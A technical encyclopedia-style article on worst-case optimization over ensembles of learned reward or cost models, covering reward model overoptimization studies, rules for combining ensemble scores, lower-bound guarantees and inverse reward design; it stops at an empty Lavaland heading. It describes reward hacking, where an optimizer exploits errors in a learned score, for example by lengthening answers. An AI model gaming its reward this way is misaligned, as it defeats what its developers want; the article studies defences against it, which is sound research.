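# Worst-case optimization over ensembles of reward or constraint models in machine learning

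## Learned rewards, overoptimization and the idea of taking the lowest score

Worst-case optimization over an ensemble is a machine learning technique for choosing among actions, answers or plans when nobody can write down an exact measure of how good they are. Developers train several models of the same quantity, usually a reward to raise or a cost to keep low. They then score each option by its least favourable prediction and look for the option with the best score. A system that searches hard for a high learned score tends to find the places where the score is wrong, and the technique guards against this.

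### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does next from what it observes. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which takes a prompt and produces each possible answer with some probability. The reward is easy to define in a video game, because the game keeps score, but hard to define for a helpful answer or a clean backflip. Having a person grade every attempt would cost far too much when training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

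*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) got round this by learning the reward as well. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward from those choices while the policy trained on the network's current predictions, and the person kept comparing new clips from the improving policy. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. A reward model is a learned function, like this network, that scores a behaviour or an answer in place of human judgement. The true reward is what people want, which the reward model only approximates.

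Reward models for language models come from much the same recipe, with written answers in place of clips. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))\big)}$$

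Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, while a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option about a 73% chance and a two-point lead about 88%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players to predict how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as likely as possible.

This formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding five points to every answer to one prompt changes no prediction. Two reward models can therefore make the same prediction for every comparison while one scores every answer lower than the other. The lower-scoring model then always supplies the lowest score, and the other has no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of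 zero.

### Two ways of optimizing against a reward model

Best-of-n, the simpler method, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left alone, this can push a language model a long way from the one the developers started with, so they usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output distribution away from that of its starting model:

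$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The KL divergence, usually measured in nats, is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. Researchers also use it as a rough measure of the amount of optimization. For best-of-n they compute it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. It is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning reaches the same score only at a much larger KL divergence.

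### When the score rises and the reward falls

Measuring when a learned score stops tracking the true reward requires a great many human labels, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy and, because gold scores take little compute, measured the policy's gold score throughout.

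As optimization goes on, the proxy score keeps climbing. The gold score climbs with it for a while, then flattens and turns down. The stretch after the turn is overoptimization: the learned score still rises while the true reward falls. For best-of-n the gold score followed a simple curve. With $s$ for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy at zero,

$$R_{\text{gold}}(s) = s\,(\alpha - \beta s)$$

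where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at $s = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the term $\beta s$ becomes $\beta \log s$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from runs with n up to 1,000 and only afterwards tested it at n = 60,000, which is a better check than most fitted curves get.

Larger proxy models and more labels gave higher gold scores. The KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not improve the curve, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

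If the proxy equaled the gold score plus independent random noise, optimizing the proxy would still raise the gold score, but by only a fraction of the proxy's gain. The fraction is half if the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variances. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, a proxy can learn to reward length itself, and the optimizer will keep lengthening answers well past the point where length helps. Several models can cancel out each other's random noise, but they may all reward length because they learned from the same labels.

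These experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but a 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes overoptimization as persisting in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in selection among finished answers, and in methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preference pairs with no separate reward model. *Reward hacking* is the broader term for getting a high learned score by exploiting errors in that score.

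Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the gold-proxy set-up to find out how much true reward a given number of comparisons can yield. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their account, the attainable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimization brings no further gain and risks doing harm. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, five hundred times as many as their smallest, but that raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40%. The exact form of this growth is less certain than its slowness, since log M without the square root fitted the data for the smallest proxy almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992). With either form, buying more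 labels is an expensive way to postpone the downturn in true reward, which makes it attractive to get more out of existing labels.

In both studies, the gold model and its proxies are neural networks, so they may resemble each other more than any reward model resembles people. Gao and colleagues raised this concern about their own design.

### Several models and their disagreements

An ensemble is a group of models, called members, that developers use together to estimate the same quantity. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) showed that ensembles of neural networks give usable estimates of uncertainty with little extra effort. The method is to train the same network several times (five by default) on all the data, each time with different random starting parameters and the examples in a different order.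 This is enough to make the members differ, because training a neural network can produce many different final parameters. An older method trains each member on its own random resample of the data, but it did worse in the paper's tests, probably because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

Each reward model for a language model is itself a large pretrained language model with a small scoring layer on top, which complicates building an ensemble. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five members on the same data with different random seeds, so only the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the examples varied. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch, each with its own seed. Developers can also vary the size or architecture of the members, or the people who label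 the data. These methods all cost money, but developers use them because an ensemble needs members that are individually accurate and whose errors aren't correlated.

Disagreement among ensemble members can signal uncertainty because they tend to disagree more on inputs far from the training data. Where data are plentiful, every member has to fit them, so the members give similar scores. Far from the data, their scores are less constrained and can differ because the members started from different parameters. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their ensembles gave less confident predictions on inputs from unfamiliar datasets. Eisenstein and colleagues saw something similar in reward models that were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Two such models from different pretraining runs picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time.

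Christiano and colleagues had already used disagreement between ensemble members in 2017. They averaged the members' rewards for training and asked the human judge to compare the pairs of clips on which the members' predictions varied most. They called this a "crude approximation" to uncertainty, and choosing pairs this way worsened performance on some tasks. When two members give the same answer clearly different scores, at least one of them is wrong, but both may be wrong even when their scores match.

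### Choosing by the lowest score

Let $x$ be an option, which may be an answer, an action or a whole policy, and let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the members' rewards for it. Worst-case optimization solves

$$\max_{x}\; \min_{i}\; R_i(x)$$

The inner minimum finds the lowest reward that any member gives to $x$, and the outer maximum picks the option whose lowest reward is highest. A twin of this problem deals with limits. If $C_i(x)$ is member $i$'s estimate of a cost, say the chance that a robot hits someone, and $d$ is the most anyone will tolerate, then $x$ is acceptable only if

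$$\max_{i}\; C_i(x) \le d$$

which is the same as requiring every member's estimate to stay within $d$. One form turns into the other: the highest lowest reward is the largest number $v$ for which some option satisfies $R_i(x) \ge v$ for all $i$. They differ in one practical respect. The reward form always ranks the options, but the constraint form can leave none standing, when each option breaks the limit according to some member.

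A small example from *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial by the operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich, shows how the reward form behaves. It compares three options across five scenarios. Here each scenario represents an ensemble member, and the last column adds the mean.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5.6 |
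| B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5.4 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6.2 |

The lowest score favours A, while the mean favours C. Three of the five members also score C above A, and C loses on the lowest score only because member 3 gave it a 3. We can't tell from the table whether that score is a warning or a mistake. The ways of combining scores in the next section differ largely in how much weight they give to such a score.

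The rule of taking the lowest score is much older than reward models. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it between 1939 and 1950 for decisions in which nobody can put probabilities on the possible states of the world. His *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats such a decision as a zero-sum game against nature, in which nature is assumed to choose the worst state for the decision-maker. The same idea became the core of robust optimization, a branch of applied mathematics that grew quickly after work by Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent El Ghaoui and others in the late 1990s. In robust optimization, the decision-maker specifies a set of values that the unknown quantities might take, called the uncertainty set, and looks for a solution that works for every value in it (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010, *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*).

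Such caution can sacrifice little performance. Bertsimas and colleagues tested it on a portfolio of ten assets, and two of their three robust methods came close to the exact probabilistic solution even when the assumed distribution of returns was correct. When they randomly perturbed the returns by up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio always beat the exact solution.

An ensemble is an uncertainty set with a handful of elements, but the analogy is imperfect because worst-case optimization protects only against possibilities inside the set. Wald could take the class of possible truths as given, and an investor can at least argue about how far returns might stray. A developer has no set of reward functions known to contain the true one, only, say, five networks from one training procedure.

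Taking the lowest score does not require the ensemble to contain the true reward. Coste and colleagues require only that at least one member not overestimate it. Eisenstein and colleagues give one example where this condition holds and one where it fails, both from real reward models for a chat assistant. In the first, one member gave an off-topic answer a positive score, which the rest of the ensemble could correct. In the second, every member gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that never addressed the question, so the lowest score was positive too. The lowest score is reliable in the first case but not the second, and how often an optimizer that searches hard ends up in each is an open question.

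## How the scores of several models are combined

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning each maximize a single number, so a developer with an ensemble has to turn the members' scores into one. Let $R_1(x), \dots, R_k(x)$ be the scores that $k$ members give an answer $x$. Work on language models mostly uses four rules:

- the mean, $\mu(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i(x)$
- the median, which is the middle score once the scores are in order, or the point halfway between the two middle scores when $k$ is even
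- the minimum, $\min_i R_i(x)$, which is worst-case aggregation
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, $\mu(x) - c\,\sigma^2(x)$, where $\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i(x)-\mu(x))^2$ measures how far apart the members are and $c$ sets how much that counts against the answer

Subtracting a multiple of the variance is an uncertainty penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues used a variant that subtracts the standard deviation, $\sigma(x)$.

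Suppose ten models in an ensemble score two answers to the same prompt. Eight models give the first answer a 2, and the other two give it a −1. All ten give the second answer a 1.2.

| Rule | Disputed answer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Median | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 1.20 |

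The mean and the median put the disputed answer first. The other rules put the rival first, though the uncertainty penalty does so only when $c$ is above about 0.14, because the variance of the disputed answer's scores is 1.44. The median would still be 2 if the two low scores were −100, since a small minority of scores doesn't affect it, however extreme they are. With the minimum, one low score is enough to put the disputed answer second, whatever the eight high scores are. Coste and colleagues found that $c = 0.5$ worked best for best-of-n. They also ran reinforcement learning with $c = 0.1$, which would give the disputed answer a score of 1.26 and put it first.

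Adding models to an ensemble to get better estimates also makes the minimum more pessimistic, since an extra model can lower the minimum but never raise it. If the models' scores behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below.

### What the lowest score guarantees

The argument for the minimum rests on the lower-bound condition: for every option the optimizer can reach, at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. Write $R^*(x)$ for the true reward and $W(x)$ for the lowest score any member gives $x$. The condition is then

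$$W(x) \le R^*(x) \quad \text{for every reachable } x$$

Different members can satisfy it for different options, so no single member has to be reliable everywhere. Let $\hat{x}$ be the option with the highest worst-case score. If the condition holds,

$$R^*(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; W(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; W(x) \quad \text{for every reachable } x$$

The left inequality is the condition applied to $\hat{x}$. The right one holds because the optimizer chose $\hat{x}$ to maximize $W$. In the example, taking the minimum selects the rival, so the developer knows that the rival's true reward is at least 1.2 without measuring it.

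The same inequalities limit what caution can cost. If $x^\circ$ is the option with the highest true reward, then

$$R^*(x^\circ) - R^*(\hat{x}) \;\le\; R^*(x^\circ) - W(x^\circ)$$

The loss is at most the amount by which the ensemble underrates the best option, however much it underrates the others. This bound can be very loose. For example, a member that scores every answer −100 satisfies the condition wherever the true reward is higher, but it makes all the worst-case scores equal and the guarantee useless.

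The condition does not rule out overoptimization, although Coste and colleagues claim it does. It only prevents the true reward from falling below the highest worst-case score found so far. Suppose the optimizer moves from an answer with a worst-case score of 1 and a true reward of 5 to an answer with a worst-case score of 2 and a true reward of 2. The condition holds for both answers, but this is still overoptimization, because the learned score has gone up while the true reward has gone down.

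The mean doesn't guarantee even that. If the disputed answer's true reward is −1, the two low-scoring members satisfy the condition, but the mean is still 2.4 points too high.

A single reachable option that violates the condition can break the guarantee. Suppose the condition holds for a million answers, none with a worst-case score above 3, but every member gives one more answer a score of 4 or higher when its true reward is −10. The optimizer will choose that answer because it has the highest worst-case score, even though the lower bounds for the other million are valid. The violation would be harmless only if some other answer had a higher worst-case score.

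This becomes more likely as the optimizer searches harder. Suppose that one in every thousand answers the policy generates is overrated in this way and outscores all the sound ones. Best-of-16 then returns such an answer about 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. Best-of-12,500, the largest search Coste and colleagues ran, would return one almost every time. An ensemble that looks safe when the optimizer searches few answers can therefore fail, with the same members, when it searches many.

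### When the condition can be expected to hold

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, proved that under certain assumptions an ensemble meets a version of the condition with high probability. Their members are policies trained with DPO, and they compute each member's reward for an answer from how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the starting model. They assume a finite list of prompts and answers, and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Each member trains on its own separate share of the comparisons, with a slightly conservative objective. With $|\mathcal{X}|$ prompts, $|\mathcal{A}|$ answers and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the proof needs

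$$L \;\ge\; \tfrac{7}{2}\,\log\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|^2}{\delta}\right)$$

members. For 100 prompts, ten answers and a 5% chance of failure, that is 43.

The number grows only logarithmically because independent errors rarely all happen at once. If each member independently had a 75% chance of overestimating an answer, all 43 would overestimate it only about four times in a million.

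Barla and colleagues then show that, with the lower bound, their method's shortfall against any comparison policy depends on how well the data cover that policy's answers. Methods without pessimism need data that cover the answers of every possible policy. Their result is the statistical counterpart of the limit on the loss above, which depends only on the error on the best option.

Splitting the data leaves each member with less to learn from. The error term in their analysis grows with the number of members, so they recommend the smallest ensemble for which the lower bound still holds. On language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they needed only two or three members to stop the decline they saw with ordinary DPO, and on two of the three models a larger ensemble did worse. The theorem requires far larger ensembles than these, so it can't fully explain the results. The proof also assumes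 that the members' errors are independent. Reward models that share a pretrained model and a set of labels may have strongly correlated errors, which weakens the case for using the minimum rather than the mean, as a later section explains.

### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derived the mean, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty from a single problem in their paper *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They describe the uncertain reward of an answer by a probability distribution. For an ensemble of $k$ models, this distribution gives each model's score a weight of $1/k$.

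Now imagine an adversary who may change the weights to $q_1, \dots, q_k$ in order to make the expected reward as low as possible. The adversary pays a price $\beta$ for every nat of KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones. The answer's effective reward is what remains after the adversary's best move:

$$\tilde{r}(x) = \min_{q}\left\{\sum_i q_i R_i(x) + \beta \sum_i q_i \log(k\,q_i)\right\}$$

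Setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero, while keeping the sum of the weights at one, gives

$$q_i = \frac{e^{-R_i(x)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{-R_j(x)/\beta}}$$

so the adversary moves weight towards the members with the lowest scores. Let $Z$ be the average of $e^{-R_i(x)/\beta}$ over the members. Then $\log(k\,q_i) = -R_i(x)/\beta - \log Z$, and the adversary's total charge comes to $-\sum_i q_i R_i(x) - \beta \log Z$. The sum in that expression cancels the expected reward, which leaves

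$$\tilde{r}(x) = -\beta \log Z = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

where the expectation is over the original, equal weights.

For the disputed answer with $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low-scoring members from 20% to 83%, which lowers the expected reward to −0.50. Adding the penalty of 0.93 for this change in weights gives an effective reward of 0.43.

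To see how the formula behaves when $\beta$ is large, expand it in powers of $1/\beta$:

$$\tilde{r} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

Here $\kappa_3$ is the third central moment, which is negative when the outliers are mostly low scores. As $\beta$ grows, every term after the first shrinks to zero, leaving only the mean, because the adversary is penalized too heavily to change the weights.

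As $\beta$ approaches zero, so does the penalty for changing the weights, and the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. If $m$ of the $k$ members share that score, the effective reward exceeds the minimum by about $\beta \log(k/m)$, which also approaches zero.

The uncertainty penalty comes from assuming that the possible rewards follow a normal distribution. All the terms after the variance are then exactly zero, and

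$$\tilde{r} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is the uncertainty penalty with $c = 1/(2\beta)$.

Ten scores that are either 2 or −1 are nothing like a normal distribution, so for the disputed answer the penalty is only an approximation to the exact formula:

| Price $\beta$ | Equivalent $c$ | Exact formula | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
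| 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.68 | −2.20 |
| 0.01 | 50 | −0.98 | −70.6 |

Hahami and colleagues divide by $k-1$ when they estimate the variance, which gives 1.6 instead of 1.44 and penalized scores of 0.60 and −2.60 in the middle two rows. The rival answer's effective reward is 1.2 for every $\beta$, because its scores are identical and reweighting them changes nothing. Under the exact formula, the disputed answer has a higher effective reward only when $\beta$ is above about 4.1.

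At $\beta = 1$ the penalty is too lenient. The two low scores lie much further from the mean than the eight high ones, and the variance doesn't depend on which side of the mean the outliers fall. At $\beta = 0.2$ the penalty is too harsh and gives the answer a lower score than any member did. Hahami and colleagues point out that no reweighting of the ensemble's scores can produce such a value.

If the ten scores are a sample from a wider range of plausible rewards, the true reward may well be lower than all ten, so a penalized score below the minimum could still be a valid lower bound. But the penalty can push the score below the minimum only where the members disagree. If all ten overrate an answer by the same amount, the variance doesn't change, and all the rules in this section overrate the answer by that amount too.

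Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the strength of the KL penalty in policy training, so that developers have no separate $c$ to tune. They concede that the two quantities have distinct roles and need not be equal, and Coste and colleagues' experiments give a reason to keep them separate. In those experiments, a KL penalty of 0.01 together with a conservative rule was enough to prevent overoptimization in reinforcement learning. Setting $\beta$ to 0.01 would make $c$ equal to 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for best-of-n, and the exact formula would give practically the minimum of the models' scores.

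For small ensembles, Hahami and colleagues recommend the uncertainty penalty over the exact formula, because a handful of scores gives poor estimates of the higher terms in the expansion. With five members, though, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. The paper contains no experiments, so its recommendations are not yet supported by evidence from training.

The paper also derives an optimistic rule. If $e^{r/\beta}$ stands for the probability that an answer with reward $r$ is optimal, averaging over the uncertainty in $r$ gives an effective reward of $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$. This is never lower than the mean, and for the disputed answer it is 1.79 at $\beta = 1$. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify pessimism, but an optimizer's tendency to find the answers whose scores are too high does. The adversary represents that tendency.

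### A common zero point and a common scale

All of this assumes that a score of 1 means the same thing from every member. Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure that, because the constant $C(x)$ in each member's scores for a prompt $x$ is arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the median and the minimum are "meaningless" if the members have different constants.

Suppose one member gives answers A and B the scores 3 and 1, and another gives them 1.5 and 2. The lowest scores are 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. Adding 5 to both of the first member's scores doesn't change its prediction for the pair, but the lowest scores become 1.5 for A and 2 for B, so B wins. The winner under the uncertainty penalty with $c = 0.5$ also switches from A to B. A still wins under the mean, by 0.75 points both before and after the change.

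Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants during training. If $J(r)$ is the usual Bradley-Terry objective, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers in a pair, they maximize

$$J(r) - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2\right]$$

with a small positive $\eta$. (The paper prints a plus sign, but pulling the sum towards zero requires a minus when the objective is maximized.) A pair with scores of 5 and 3 becomes a pair with scores of 1 and −1. The gap stays at two points, so the predicted preference is the same, and zero now means roughly "as good as the average of the two answers people compared". On prompts unlike any in the training data, nothing pins the constant down directly, and the members could drift apart again.

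Coste and colleagues describe no correction for differences between their models' zero points. Their models are so alike that the zero points may have stayed close. If they didn't, some of the low scores reflect a model's zero point rather than the quality of the answer.

Scores can also be corrected after training. Barla and colleagues subtract each member's average score for the logged answers to the same prompt, using data that member was not trained on. Their lower bound is therefore on how much better an answer is than a typical logged one. Models trained on labels for single answers, such as "factually consistent" or "not consistent", need no correction because the labels already set the threshold for a good answer.

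Differences in scale are a subtler problem. In principle the Bradley-Terry formula sets the scale, because a wider gap between scores means a stronger predicted preference, but members can differ in how confident they are. Hahami and colleagues note that training on plain choices gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label, which makes a model's scores match real probabilities less closely. A member with exaggerated scores will give the lowest score to most of the poor answers and hardly any of the good ones, so its influence depends on its overconfidence as well as its judgement.

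Multiplying all the members' scores by the same factor can change which answer the uncertainty penalty favors. With $c = 0.1$, the disputed answer beats the rival by 1.26 to 1.20. If every score in the ensemble is doubled, the disputed answer loses by 2.22 to 2.40, because doubling the scores quadruples the variance but only doubles the mean. A value of $c$ that works for one ensemble may therefore be wrong for another with larger scores. The minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation don't have this problem, since both double when the scores do.

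In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) traced the offset problem to the general fact that the arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry reward affects any non-linear transformation of it. They subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels the constant, and then take the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. The result rises almost linearly with the score for answers well below the reference and flattens above it.

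Adding these transformed scores produces a softer version of the veto. Wang and colleagues combined a reward model for helpfulness with one for harmlessness. If one answer beats its reference with probability 0.9 on both properties, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99, the raw scores of each answer add up to 4.39. After the transformation, the balanced answer scores higher because the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both properties. That probability is 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the other. This interpretation assumes that the judgements on the two properties are independent for a given answer, which is much harder to defend for an ensemble whose members all estimate the same thing.

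The method's objective also depends on the reference answer. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. If they had used a refusal for helpfulness too, most answers would have landed on the flat part of the curve, where good and excellent answers score almost the same. The choice of reference point can also change which plan has the best worst case in inverse reward design.

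## Planning for the worst plausible reward in inverse reward design

In inverse reward design, the ensemble members are samples from a probability distribution over what a designer might have meant by the reward she wrote, rather than neural networks trained with different seeds. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method, using the example of Alice, an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava. Her reward has no term for lava, so a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight into it.

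### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce behavior they truly consider good in the environment they tested.

The reward of a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The features $\phi(\xi)$ might count the steps on dirt and on grass, and $w$ gives each feature its weight. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the true ones and $\tilde M$ the training environment. A robot that plans with $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ produces paths with some average feature counts $\tilde\phi$, and that behavior is worth $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ to Alice. The observation model is

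$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\beta$ measures how good a designer she is. If $\beta = 1$, she is about 7.4 times as likely to write a reward that leads to behavior worth 10 to her as one that leads to behavior worth 8. Two rewards that lead to the same training behavior are equally likely, however differently they would steer the robot elsewhere.

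Bayes' rule turns this around to give a posterior, the distribution over true weights after seeing Alice's reward:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi(w')\big)\,dw'$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, and $\tilde\phi(w')$ stands for the feature counts the robot would have produced if Alice had written $w'$.

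The training environment has no lava, so the lava count is zero for every reward Alice could have written. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the numerator or on $\tilde Z(w)$. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior. The robot correctly learns a good deal about dirt and grass from Alice's tests, but nothing about lava.

### Approximating the normalizer

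Leaving out $\tilde Z(w)$ would favor weights that give every path a high reward, because they make the numerator large whatever Alice wrote. But computing it exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward she might have written, of which there may be infinitely many, and evaluating the integral again for each candidate $w$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations.

One replaces the integral with a sum over a finite sample of rewards $w_1, \dots, w_N$. The robot plans in the training environment with each sampled reward and records the feature counts $\phi_i$. Adding the candidate's own feature counts, $\phi_w$, helped in practice:

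$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_w) + \sum_{i} \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_i)$$

(The paper prints the added term without the exponential, apparently by mistake.)

The other approximation integrates over paths instead of rewards:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int \exp\!\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behavior. The robot works out what Alice's reward would make it do in the training environment, treats that behavior as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers the weights that would explain the demonstrations. $\beta$ is larger when the robot assumes Alice is a better designer.

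### Two worst-case planners

The robot now draws a set of weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ from the posterior and plans with them. Maximizing the average reward would waste the uncertainty, because a path's expected reward is the same as its reward under the mean weights. If the prior for lava is centered on zero, the mean lava weight is zero and the robot drives in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned for the worst sample instead, in two ways. The trajectory-wide planner picks one worst sample for the whole path:

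$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(\xi)$$

The per-step planner picks a worst sample separately for each state $s_t$ along the path:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \sum_{s_t\in\xi}\; \min_i\; w_i^\top\phi(s_t)$$

The per-step planner is more conservative, since a sum of minima can never exceed the minimum of the sums. Suppose a path crosses one cell each of two unfamiliar terrains, A and B. One reward sample assigns −5 to A and +5 to B, and another assigns +5 to A and −5 to B. The path's total is zero under both samples, so its trajectory-wide score is zero. Its per-step score is −10, because the planner counts −5 for each cell even though neither sample assigns −5 to both.

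If A and B are both worth −5, though, both samples overestimate the path by 10 points and the per-step score is exactly right. The trajectory-wide score is a lower bound on the path's true reward only if at least one sample doesn't overestimate the whole path. The per-step score is a lower bound as long as each step has some sample that doesn't overestimate it, which is a much easier condition to meet.

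This matters when samples are few. Suppose the robot has 20 samples and may meet three kinds of unfamiliar terrain, and each sample independently has a one-in-five chance of penalizing each kind. There is a 97% chance that every kind is penalized by at least one sample, but only a 15% chance that at least one sample penalizes all three. In a preliminary comparison, the per-step planner was substantially more robust, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested this as the reason. If they are right, the planner's advantage comes partly from a crude approximation of the posterior and might shrink with more samples.

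### Where to put zero

Both planners can change their choice when the designer encodes the same features differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. For illustration, suppose $a_1$ is better than $a_2$ by 10 points according to one sample and worse by 1 according to another. If the features are all zero for $a_2$, $a_2$ is worth zero under both samples, $a_1$ is worth 10 or −1, and the robot picks $a_2$ because its worst case is better. If the features are all zero for $a_1$ instead, $a_2$ is worth −10 or 1, and the robot picks $a_1$. The robot picks the action whose features are zero unless the other action is better under every sample. Averaged over the two samples, $a_1$ is better by 4.5 points under either encoding.

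The per-prompt offset in reward models causes the same trouble. Better inference wouldn't fix it, because adding a constant vector to the features leaves the posterior unchanged, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove. The evidence is about which behavior is better than which, so the designer has to choose a reference point. They tried three:

- The initial state. Its features become zero, so staying put is worth zero under every sample, and the robot tends to stay where it is when the samples disagree strongly.
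- The training feature counts. The robot subtracts $\tilde\phi$, and when in doubt tries to match the mix of features it would have seen in training.
- The log normalizer. The robot subtracts $c_i = \log\int \exp(w_i^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$ from a path's reward under sample $i$. What remains is the log probability that a nearly optimal agent with weights $w_i$ would take that path, so a path scores badly if the sample rates many alternatives higher.

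The training feature counts worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was because the training and test environments were similar, so the robot could usually find a path like the ones it knew. They expected the best choice to depend on the situation.

### The Lavaland experiments

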